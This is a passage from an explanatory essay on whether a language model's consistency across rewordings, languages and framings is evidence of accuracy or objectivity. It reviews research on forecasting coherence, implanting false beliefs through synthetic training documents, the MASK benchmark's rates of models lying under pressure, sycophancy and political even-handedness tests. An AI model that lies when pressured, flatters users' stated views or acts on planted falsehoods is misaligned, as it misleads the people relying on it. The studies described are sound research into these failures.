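The study then compared forecasters built on eight models, using questions whose outcomes were already known. More consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. Across all ten checks, the correlation between trading profit and Brier score was 0.62 for questions from prediction markets and 0.49 for questions based on news articles. The check on conditional forecasts had some of the highest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71, while the check on rewording had only 0.57 and 0.13. For the check on opposites, the correlation on news questions was −0.36, meaning that forecasters that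 were more consistent on that check tended to be less accurate.

These comparisons cover only a few forecasters, and better models may simply be better at both tasks. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) also found that more coherent models forecast the stock market more accurately, although the models differed more in coherence than in accuracy. But simple coherence checks may no longer separate the best models. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two such checks. One tested whether a model wrongly gave bitcoin a higher chance of passing $220,000 than of passing $200,000, which it would have to pass first.

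*Latent Coherence* (2026) provides evidence about individual answers. It tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, which says that

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)P(\text{not } B).$$

The questions had exact known answers, so the size of each violation could be compared with the error. Within every model, large violations indicated inaccurate answers. Two of the models were within about two percentage points of coherence on average. As with agreement across framings, a small violation is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a set of probabilities can obey the law and all be wrong.

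Making a model's forecasts more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts for related questions so that they fitted together better. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster can also pass several consistency checks, including those on rewording and on opposites, by giving every event a 50% chance, though such forecasts are of little use.

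Training for accuracy has also made one model somewhat more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewarded a small Qwen 3 model for accurate forecasts and then gave it the consistency checks from 2024. The profit a trader could make from its inconsistencies fell by 15% overall, although its forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success in improving accuracy and consistency together. They started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news but often gave conflicting forecasts for related questions. Moving its forecasts to nearby values that were fully consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A language model with no special training for the task also removed every conflict they measured, but its forecasts were 4.0% worse than the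 originals. The best method used a model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and then revise them. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, leaving only the questions and probabilities, the improvement in accuracy shrank to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the evidence and arguments in the reasoning, which the model could use to decide which of two conflicting forecasts to change.

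## Why a model can agree with itself and be wrong

A model can make the same mistake, called a shared error, under many framings of a question because its answers all draw on the same training. Lopez-Paz describes an image classifier that learned to tell cows from camels using pictures in which most cows stood on grass and most camels on sand. It relied on the background, so it labelled cows on beaches as camels. Someone who photographed one of those cows from 20 angles would probably get the same wrong label each time.

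### Many readings of one source

The philosopher of science William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that we have good reason to think something is real if we can detect it in several independent ways. He called this robustness, and warned that it can be illusory. In evolutionary biology, a series of mathematical models gave the same result, that natural selection between groups of organisms has little effect, but the models shared simplifying assumptions that made such selection look weak.

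The biologist Richard Levins suggested in 1966 that agreement is useful even between models known to be simplified, as long as they simplify in different ways. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that biologists rarely know that one of their models is true. If one is, a result that all the models share is also true, but if all of them are false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence. The agreement might come from something the models have in common and not from the world. Levins replied that comparing models separates the conclusions that depend on their common biological core from those that depend on their simplifications. Michael Weisberg added in 2006 that biologists then need observations to find out whether real populations have that common core.

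Different framings of one model have the same trained network as their common core, so comparing them can't show whether the training is right.

A formula from statistics shows how little each additional framing adds. Suppose a model estimates a quantity under $k$ framings. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $r$. The error of the average then has the variance

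$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)r\bigr].$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/k$. The number of independent readings that would give the same variance as the $k$ correlated ones is therefore

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5, 20 framings count as $20/10.5 \approx 1.9$ independent readings. As $k$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r = 2$, so even a million framings would count as fewer than two.

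The paraphrase experiments by Faghih and colleagues allow a rough estimate of $r$ for one model. GPT-4.1 answered 73.7% of the TruthfulQA wordings correctly on average, but it answered 58.5% of the questions correctly under every wording and 14.3% under none. If its failures had been independent, it would have failed all of five wordings on only about 0.1% of the questions. When answers are simply right or wrong, $r$ is the variance of $p_i$, the share of wordings of question $i$ that the model gets right, divided by the largest variance possible with the same average. The other 27.2% of the questions had an average $p_i$ of 0.56, and the variance is smallest if each of them had exactly that value. So

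$$r \ge \frac{0.585 + 0.272 \times 0.56^2 - 0.737^2}{0.737 \times 0.263} \approx 0.65.$$

Correcting for the small number of wordings per question lowers this to roughly 0.6, so even an unlimited number of rewordings would count as no more than about 1.7 independent ones. Some of the failures may be refusals or faults in the answer key, but if GPT-4.1 got a question wrong under one wording, it would usually have got it wrong under another.

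### Implanting a falsehood

Researchers can study shared error directly by creating one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Another language model wrote the documents, which took forms such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. One of the claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In all, they implanted 24 falsehoods of four kinds, one at a time:

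| Kind of falsehood | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| An egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

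Slocum and colleagues first asked about each claim directly, then in ways that only touched on it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also put pressure on the model by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. A judge model decided whether each reply fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear replies.

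The models used most of the falsehoods in the indirect tasks and kept to them under pressure, sometimes citing supporting details from the invented documents to persuade the opposing model. Models that had only read the false claim in their prompt also used it in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged.

The egregious falsehoods were the main exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Changing the framing exposed this error, presumably because the model had learned so much that contradicts it. On most measures, the probability the original model assigned to each falsehood explained about 60% of the variation across claims in whether they took hold.

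Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen 3 32B, a reasoning model, and told it to look for contradictions and question its own knowledge. Letting it reason for up to 1,200 tokens did almost nothing to correct it. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose the implanted temperature, 450°F. Faghih and colleagues found that a model answers more consistently when it reasons first, but here the extra reasoning started from the same false belief.

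The effect depended on the documents agreeing with each other and stating the claim clearly. Citing well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference. Using more kinds of document had little effect on answers to direct questions but made the claim appear much more widely in answers to indirect ones. Agreement across many contexts is therefore not a reliable sign of truth, because a single author can produce it by repeating a falsehood in many forms.

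Slocum and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. It usually labelled the implanted claims true and the facts they replaced false. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, they trained classifiers specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These identified most of the falsehoods, but only two of the five about events before the training data ended and none about later events.

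A prompt can also supply the shared error if a model has learned to accept claims placed there. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen 3 8B on documents, each preceded by a statement of the claim it supported. They then put new false claims in the same part of the prompt. Before this training, the model acted on such a claim without mentioning its source 9% of the time. That rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Under push-back, the model dropped the new claims more easily than claims it had been individually trained to believe. Still, a user who couldn't see that part of the prompt could reword a question many times and keep getting the same false answer.

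### What a model believes and what is true

These experiments suggest that consistency is better evidence of what a model believes than of what is true. The reasoning behind C3, Wu and colleagues' measure of stability, supports this. They picture a model as having a store of basic statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe". An answer should stay stable across contexts if it follows from these statements. But if one of the statements is false, the answers that follow from it will be just as stable.

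*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes consistency part of its definition of belief. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when it has no incentive to deceive, provided that the answer fits its replies to related questions. The benchmark asks each neutral question three times and adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the replies conflict, it records that the model has no belief. A separate prompt gives the model a task in which a false statement would serve some other goal, such as writing a press statement. The model lies if its statement contradicts its belief, and it is accurate if its belief matches the facts.

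The claim about cakes shows how honesty and accuracy can come apart:

| | The model believes 350°F (true) | The model believes 450°F (false) |
|---|---|---|
| It says what it believes | Honest and accurate | Honest and inaccurate |
| It says the opposite under pressure | A false lie | A lie that happens to be true |

Both models in the top row give the same answer under every framing. A tester who measures only consistency can't tell them apart.

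Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 such cases. Among the leading models they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Larger models also passed the checks for consistent belief more often. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its last answer had been true, its reply matched their verdict 83.6% of the time.

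These models are now old, but later results also show that honesty doesn't simply follow from capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that, in tests using the same method, neither larger size nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of about 45% for Code World Model, a programming model from Meta, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The higher score suggests developers can do a lot to reduce lying under pressure.

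A model's answer may change with the framing either because the model has no settled belief or because it has one but gives a different answer. Ren and colleagues distinguish these cases by avoiding pressure prompts that offer new evidence, since those could change the belief.

### Looking for truth inside the model

Some researchers have tried to bypass what models say and find the truth in their internal activity, using consistency as the only guide. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a yes-or-no question, adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's internal activity for each. A small classifier, called a probe, turns the two records into $p^+$, the probability that "Yes" is right, and $p^-$, the probability that "No" is right.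 Without seeing any correct answers, the probe learns to minimise

$$L = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe for giving both answers a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after they were adjusted for bias towards one label. The probes' accuracy also varied about half as much from prompt to prompt. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't. The method seemed able to find an answer that didn't depend on the framing.

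The loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true". If a probe labels every true statement false and every false statement true, the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation still add up to 1. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by reporting whichever direction was more accurate, which requires knowing the correct answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes much further. Let $h$ be any property that a question either has ($h = 1$) or lacks ($h = 0$), such as containing an even number of letters. Consider a probe that sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss is

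$$\bigl[h - (1 - (1 - h))\bigr]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0 + 0 = 0,$$

because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is always zero. A probe that counts letters is therefore a perfect solution, even though it has nothing to do with truth.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The probes were meant to detect whether each review was positive, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%), and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, also chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Simpler methods with no consistency term behaved much the same way, so the probes seem to find whatever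 stands out most in the model's activity.

### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this by demanding more coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a model label a whole set of examples, such as solutions to mathematics problems, as true or false. It looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

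$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ from all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. It usually keeps changes that raise the score, but early on it also accepts some that lower it, to avoid getting stuck.

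Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of models trained on correct or human labels and with CCS:

| Task | ICM | Correct or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

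They also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to choose the better of two poems. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun.

Later work suggests that the three successful tasks were fairly easy. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues measured how much other methods could close the performance gap between a model given no examples and one given correctly labeled examples. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100%.

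They also found that the TruthfulQA result depended partly on the answer key. The consistency rule required all false answers to a question to have the same label, so if the model recognised one as false, the rule labelled the others false too. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the third task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the run was complete, and someone without the correct labels wouldn't have known when to stop.

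Even a method that worked as intended could settle on the wrong concept. Suppose a model can label ten popular myths either by what experts accept or by what most people believe. Both sets of labels are free of contradictions. If the model predicts each label from the others with a probability of 0.8 for the expert labels and 0.9 for the popular ones, the log probabilities sum to $10 \ln 0.8 = -2.2$ and $10 \ln 0.9 = -1.1$. The method would choose the popular beliefs because they have the higher score.

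*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of this kind in tests of CCS and several other methods, including a substitute for ICM that needs less computation. Most methods became more than 10 percentage points less accurate when a prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Another test asked which political statements from a fact-checking website were correct. The speaker's political leaning was unrelated to accuracy in this set, yet all but one type of method followed leaning more closely than truth. The methods were also nearly as confident on value judgements that have no correct answer as they were on mathematics. Combining many probes helped in some cases, but not reliably.

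The main theoretical result of *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) is that such methods should work if the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that produced the data. This fits both the successes and the failures. Models have learned a lot about school mathematics, so making their labels more coherent also makes them more accurate. If the training text contains errors that are consistent with each other, the same procedure can produce labels that repeat those errors.

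### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer under different framings. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind recorded a model's reply to a plain question, then trained the model to reply in the same way when the prompt also contained a misleading cue, such as the user's opinion. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic. The training used the model's own replies as targets, so it didn't require knowing the correct answers.

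The effect on accuracy depends on how often users are right. Seo and colleagues' averages allow a rough calculation for models that answer 57% of neutral questions correctly. When the user suggests the right answer, such models are right about 77% of the time:

$$0.57 \times 0.955 + 0.43 \times 0.528 \approx 0.77.$$

When the user suggests a wrong one, they are right about 50% of the time:

$$0.57 \times 0.805 + 0.43 \times 0.096 \approx 0.50.$$

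A model that always repeated its neutral answer would be right 57% of the time, whether the user's suggestion was right or wrong. It would correct mistaken users more often than the sycophantic model does, but it would also contradict 43% of the users who were right. If more than about a quarter of users' suggestions were right, it would be less accurate overall than the sycophantic model. But that comparison makes the sycophantic model look better than it is, because the right answers it gains go to people who already had them.

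Consistency training also can't remove errors shared across prompts. If the model's answer to the neutral prompt is wrong, it learns to give that answer for every version of the prompt, and the disagreement that might have warned a user disappears. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and gives stable answers to 90% of those and to 30% of the rest. A stable answer is then right with probability $0.63/(0.63 + 0.09) = 87.5\%$. If training makes every answer stable without changing the model's accuracy, that probability falls to 70%. Sutradhar and Roger describe a similar problem. They rewarded a model for not mentioning that a false claim came from its prompt, and they warn that this makes their tests of belief harder to trust.

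Repeatedly training a model on its own answers can also make it less accurate. Shrivastava and colleagues had models label examples, learn from those labels and then label more. With about 2,000 examples, this worked almost as well as training on correct labels. With about 30,000, some models collapsed to 50% to 55% accuracy on true-or-false tasks, while training on correct labels added about ten percentage points. Using one fixed set of labels prevented the collapse, but the larger set of examples still brought no improvement.

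### Agreement between different models

Asking several models should reveal mistakes that only one of them makes, but it helps less if their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. If each picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The models' errors were correlated, and the correlation was stronger between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models.

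Some of this may be due to the questions. Certain wrong options are more tempting than others, and the questions that good models still get wrong may be the ones with a tempting wrong option. But for someone who relies on agreement, the reason makes little difference. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. With independent errors and random choices among the wrong options, an answer they agree on is right with probability

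$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04/3} \approx 98\%.$$

Now suppose they are both wrong on 15% of questions and choose the same wrong option on nine tenths of those. They are both right on 75% of questions, so the probability is

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.135} \approx 85\%,$$

which is only slightly better than trusting either model alone. Correlated errors also affect the common practice of having one model grade another, because a grader that makes the same mistake will mark it as correct. A panel of models from different developers is therefore better than 20 framings of one model, but the number of models overstates how many independent opinions it contains.

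### Evidence from outside the model

What the earlier checks lack is a source whose errors have a different origin. Suppose a model's stable answer to a yes-or-no question is right 70% of the time, and an independent source is right 90% of the time. If the two agree, the answer is right with probability

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 95\%.$$

Suppose instead that the source copied much of its content from texts the model was trained on, so that it is right on 95% of the questions the model gets right but repeats the model's error on 80% of those the model gets wrong. Agreement then raises the probability that the model's answer is right only from 70% to about 73%.

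Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering, may or may not provide independent evidence. A survey map made from new measurements would be good evidence of which side of the Nile the Sphinx is on, but a web page that repeats text from the training data adds little. Either way, retrieval lets a user trace a claim to its source. That is much harder with a claim learned in training, where Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of the documents made no clear difference.

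A model can calculate an answer instead of recalling it, and anyone can repeat the calculation. A model that always gets the statistics question about house values wrong could write a short program that adds $5,000 to each value and computes the standard deviation before and after. The program would show that the standard deviation doesn't change. But the model still has to choose the right calculation. The models in Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment ran their own code, and their estimates still moved towards what the user wanted.

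An experiment tests a claim against the subject itself, which provides the kind of separate route to an answer that convergent objectivity requires. Someone who doubts the advice to bake cakes at 450°F can bake one at each temperature and compare them. The result depends on the oven and the batter, which 40,000 invented documents can't change. Someone other than the model should judge the cakes, because its false belief could affect its verdict even if it saw photographs of them.

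## Questions on which perspectives differ for good reason

People who know all the same facts may still disagree about whether a desperate father should rob a shop to pay for his daughter's surgery, because they give different weight to the child, the law and the shopkeeper. No experiment can settle the question. Even if it has a correct answer, people have no agreed way to find it, so nobody can check a model's verdict against it. A model can still give the same facts in every language, avoid contradicting itself and treat competing positions fairly.

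### One territory in several languages

Many disputes combine questions of fact with questions of judgement. For *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list and asked models about each one in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. The model had to choose between the claimants, and a typical question was whether Crimea is a territory of Russia or Ukraine. For 161 of the territories, the list named a single country in control.

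GPT-4, in its version of March 2023, named the controlling country 76.9% of the time when the question was in that country's language, and 63.2% of the time when it was in another claimant's. Li and colleagues divide the difference by the second figure to measure the bias:

$$\frac{76.9 - 63.2}{63.2} \approx 22\%.$$

The bias rose to 34% when GPT-4 had to begin its reply with "As a citizen of" the country whose language it was using, and fell to 10% when it had to begin with "As a UN peacekeeper".

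But the peacekeeper role didn't always make the answers more consistent. Israel controls the Golan Heights, though other countries generally regard it as Syrian. Without a role, GPT-4 chose Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. As a peacekeeper, it chose Israel in Hebrew and Syria in Arabic. On territories with no single controller, its answers in different languages matched 65.6% of the time without a role and 56.3% as a peacekeeper.

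When the question about Crimea was in Russian, GPT-4 chose Russia but mentioned that Ukraine's claim has international recognition. In Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and added that the annexation was illegal. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because "a territory of" can mean either that a country governs a place or that it has a right to it. Like the length of a moving rod, the question is incomplete. It becomes easier to answer when divided into parts:

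| Question about Crimea | Answer | Should the answer depend on the language? |
|---|---|---|
| Who has controlled it since 2014? | Russia | No |
| Who claims it? | Russia and Ukraine | No |
| Whose territory do other countries generally consider it? | Ukraine's | No |
| What grounds does each side give? | Russia cites historical ties and a referendum; Ukraine cites its recognised borders and international law | No |
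| Which claim is better? | It depends on how much weight borders, history and residents' wishes deserve | No, though it can change if the user specifies a standard |

A model has to attribute each side's grounds, because they are facts about what that side argues. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state media articles and how a language model compared their coverage of Crimea without being told which country each set came from. Russian state media reported 96.77% support in the 2014 referendum, while Ukrainian state media described the vote as a violation of international law. A model can report in any language that Russia cites the 96.77% figure, but whether that figure reflects what residents wanted is a separate question of fact.

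More recent models' answers still vary with the language. In September 2026, Chupilkin (*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The statements came in pairs. In one, the pro-Russian statement based a legitimate claim to Crimea on historical ties, and the pro-Ukrainian statement based one on recognised borders. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a balance between −100 and 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but the balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

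A balance of zero wouldn't necessarily be more objective, because the evidence may favour one statement in a pair. The variation between languages is harder to defend, since the statements were supposed to mean the same in every language. Chupilkin relied on automatic translation and checks, so some of the variation may come from poor translations, particularly in languages with little training text. Poor translation seems less likely to explain the difference between Russian and Ukrainian. Across 35 countries, the balance in a country's languages also tended to be more favourable to Russia where the public viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57). Models may have learned these views from their training text, but Chupilkin didn't trace the views to that text.

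### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun's moral dilemmas, by contrast, give a model all the facts at the start. One is about the father who might rob a shop, a repairman who has just finished a job at one that would be easy to rob. The model read a statement that he should rob the shop or a statement that he should not, and had to agree or disagree before giving its reasons. Elkins and Chun ran both versions, and two longer ones that also mentioned the goal of saving his daughter, 30 times each on each of the 16 models.

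Someone who puts the daughter's health first may support the robbery, and someone who puts the law first may oppose it. Neither can accept both statements, because that would mean recommending the robbery and recommending against it. People's values determine which statement they accept, but adding "not" to a sentence gives nobody a new reason for or against the robbery.

Across all 14 dilemmas, the models agreed with the two short statements this often:

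| Models | Agreed that people should act | Agreed that they should not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four models from Chinese developers | 37% | 79% | 116% |

A total below 100% can in principle be coherent, because a model can reject both statements, but a total above 100% can't be. Even if a model's verdict varied at random between runs, no single verdict could both support and oppose the action. The Chinese models' total therefore shows that the wording changed some of their verdicts.

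The forced choice distorted the results. Elkins and Chun's simple count treats any disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. Human coders read a sample of 198 replies, 102 of which had been counted as support. They found that 39 of those 102 didn't support the action, and in 25 of the 39 the model's reasoning opposed it. With every model weighted equally, support for the actions rose from about 28% under "should" to 42% under "should not" when measured by the forced choices, but fell from 34% to 26% when measured by the human labels. The sample is too small to make these figures precise, but they suggest that many apparent reversals occurred because models that opposed the action chose the wrong option.

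Reasoning before answering seems to make answers more consistent. Across the four versions, support for the actions varied by up to 47 percentage points in Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points with it. But this test only measures consistency, so a model that recommended every robbery, however it was asked, would pass.

### The same treatment for opposite requests

Early studies of models' politics often used questionnaires. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that used the Political Compass Test, a multiple-choice quiz about political views. Most of these studies forced models to pick one of the options. When Röttger and colleagues removed that requirement, the models gave substantively different answers. The answers also changed depending on how models were forced to choose, how the prompt was phrased, and whether models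 could reply at length. A quiz score is therefore a poor guide to the answers users will see.

Two developers have since published tests that use more ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies to each pair were similar in helpfulness, depth and strength of evidence. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

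OpenAI's stated principle in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is that "model objectivity should be invariant to prompt slant". OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. All the models did worst on charged questions, especially liberal ones.

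These tests come close to Douglas's value-neutral objectivity, and their main advantage is that nobody has to decide which party is right. They also address a common complaint about political bias. Harrison (2025) reports Stanford research in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' replies, and more users trusted replies from models instructed to be neutral. The subject is itself political, and Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI".

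Opposite requests are rarely equivalent framings. In one of OpenAI's charged liberal questions, the user asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. In the conservative counterpart, the user says the country "is being invaded" and asks why it doesn't use the military. The users make different claims, so a good reply to each would correct different things. Comparing the replies also can't detect a fault they share. A model that wrote equally inflammatory essays for both parties could do well on Anthropic's measure. OpenAI's would penalise both essays because it grades each one separately.

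The scores depend on the grader, too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded for Anthropic, and human raters agreed on 85% in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The scores also depend on the prompt. Anthropic tested its own models with their usual hidden instructions, which ask for even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

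In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 16 languages. They had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics, such as immigration and AI regulation. A model judge rated 14.5% of the pairs of opposing passages as uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. All 11 models favoured the same side on these topics. Three judges from different developers rated between 86% and 97% of the same pairs as even-handed.

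The neutral passages show how hard it is to define a midpoint. For each model, language and topic, Amayuelas and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral ones on a scale between them. Only 12% of the variation in where the neutral passages fell was systematic. The other 88% was among passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic, and they attribute it to the wording of the prompts. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12%. The study used only one translation of each prompt, so some of the effect of language may come from the translator's phrasing.

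Tests for prejudice against social groups have a similar weakness. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) compared positive and negative versions of the same stereotype, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". On one benchmark, the measured bias was on average twice as large with negative questions as with positive ones, so a developer who tested only positive questions would have underestimated it.

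### False balance

Equal treatment can create false balance, which means presenting two positions as similarly well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Some of Anthropic's prompts ask what research supports a position, and its grader checks whether both replies present similarly strong evidence. If nearly all the research supports one side, an accurate pair of replies should fail that check.

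Suppose a test contains 100 pairs, and in 10 of them only one side has good evidence. A model that reported the evidence accurately and treated the other 90 pairs evenly would score 90%, while a model that also treated those 90 evenly but invented equally strong evidence for the weaker side in the other 10 would score 100%. Differences of a few points near the top of the scale therefore don't show which model is more objective.

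The results on climate change are hard to interpret because they mix questions of fact with choices of policy. Amayuelas and colleagues asked for passages supporting and opposing environmental policies. People can reasonably disagree about a carbon tax, but a passage against one is weaker if it has to deny that human emissions warm the planet. If the two passages are uneven, the cause might be political bias or the evidence itself. As with Crimea, one has to separate fact from policy before deciding how much balance to expect.

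In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". This is a sensible limit, but people may disagree about where consensus exists. The even-handedness score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a chatbot could make the same number of errors about each party and still seem fair. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

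### Reporting the range of views

A model can also describe the main positions without choosing between them. This turns a question of judgement into questions of fact, because people on both sides can agree that Russia cites historical ties and Ukraine cites its borders. It also guards against presenting one claimant's case as settled fact and leaving out the other claimants. *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, calls this error erasure.

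Setting out the arguments may also make a model's answers more consistent. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) describes a method in which a model looks up documents and weighs the competing arguments in them before answering. On questions from Li and colleagues' collection, GPT-4o's English answers named the controlling country 15% more often with this method than with ordinary retrieval, and its answers in three languages all named it 19.6% more often. Neither figure measures whether the model described each side's arguments fairly.

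It is hard to decide which views to include and how much space each deserves. A reply about Crimea could weight views by how many governments, people or specialists in international law hold them. These methods can give different results and, as with averages over prompts, nothing inside the model determines which one is right. A list of views can also be unhelpful to someone who has to act, such as the repairman, who presumably already knows that people disagree about theft.

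### Answering from stated values

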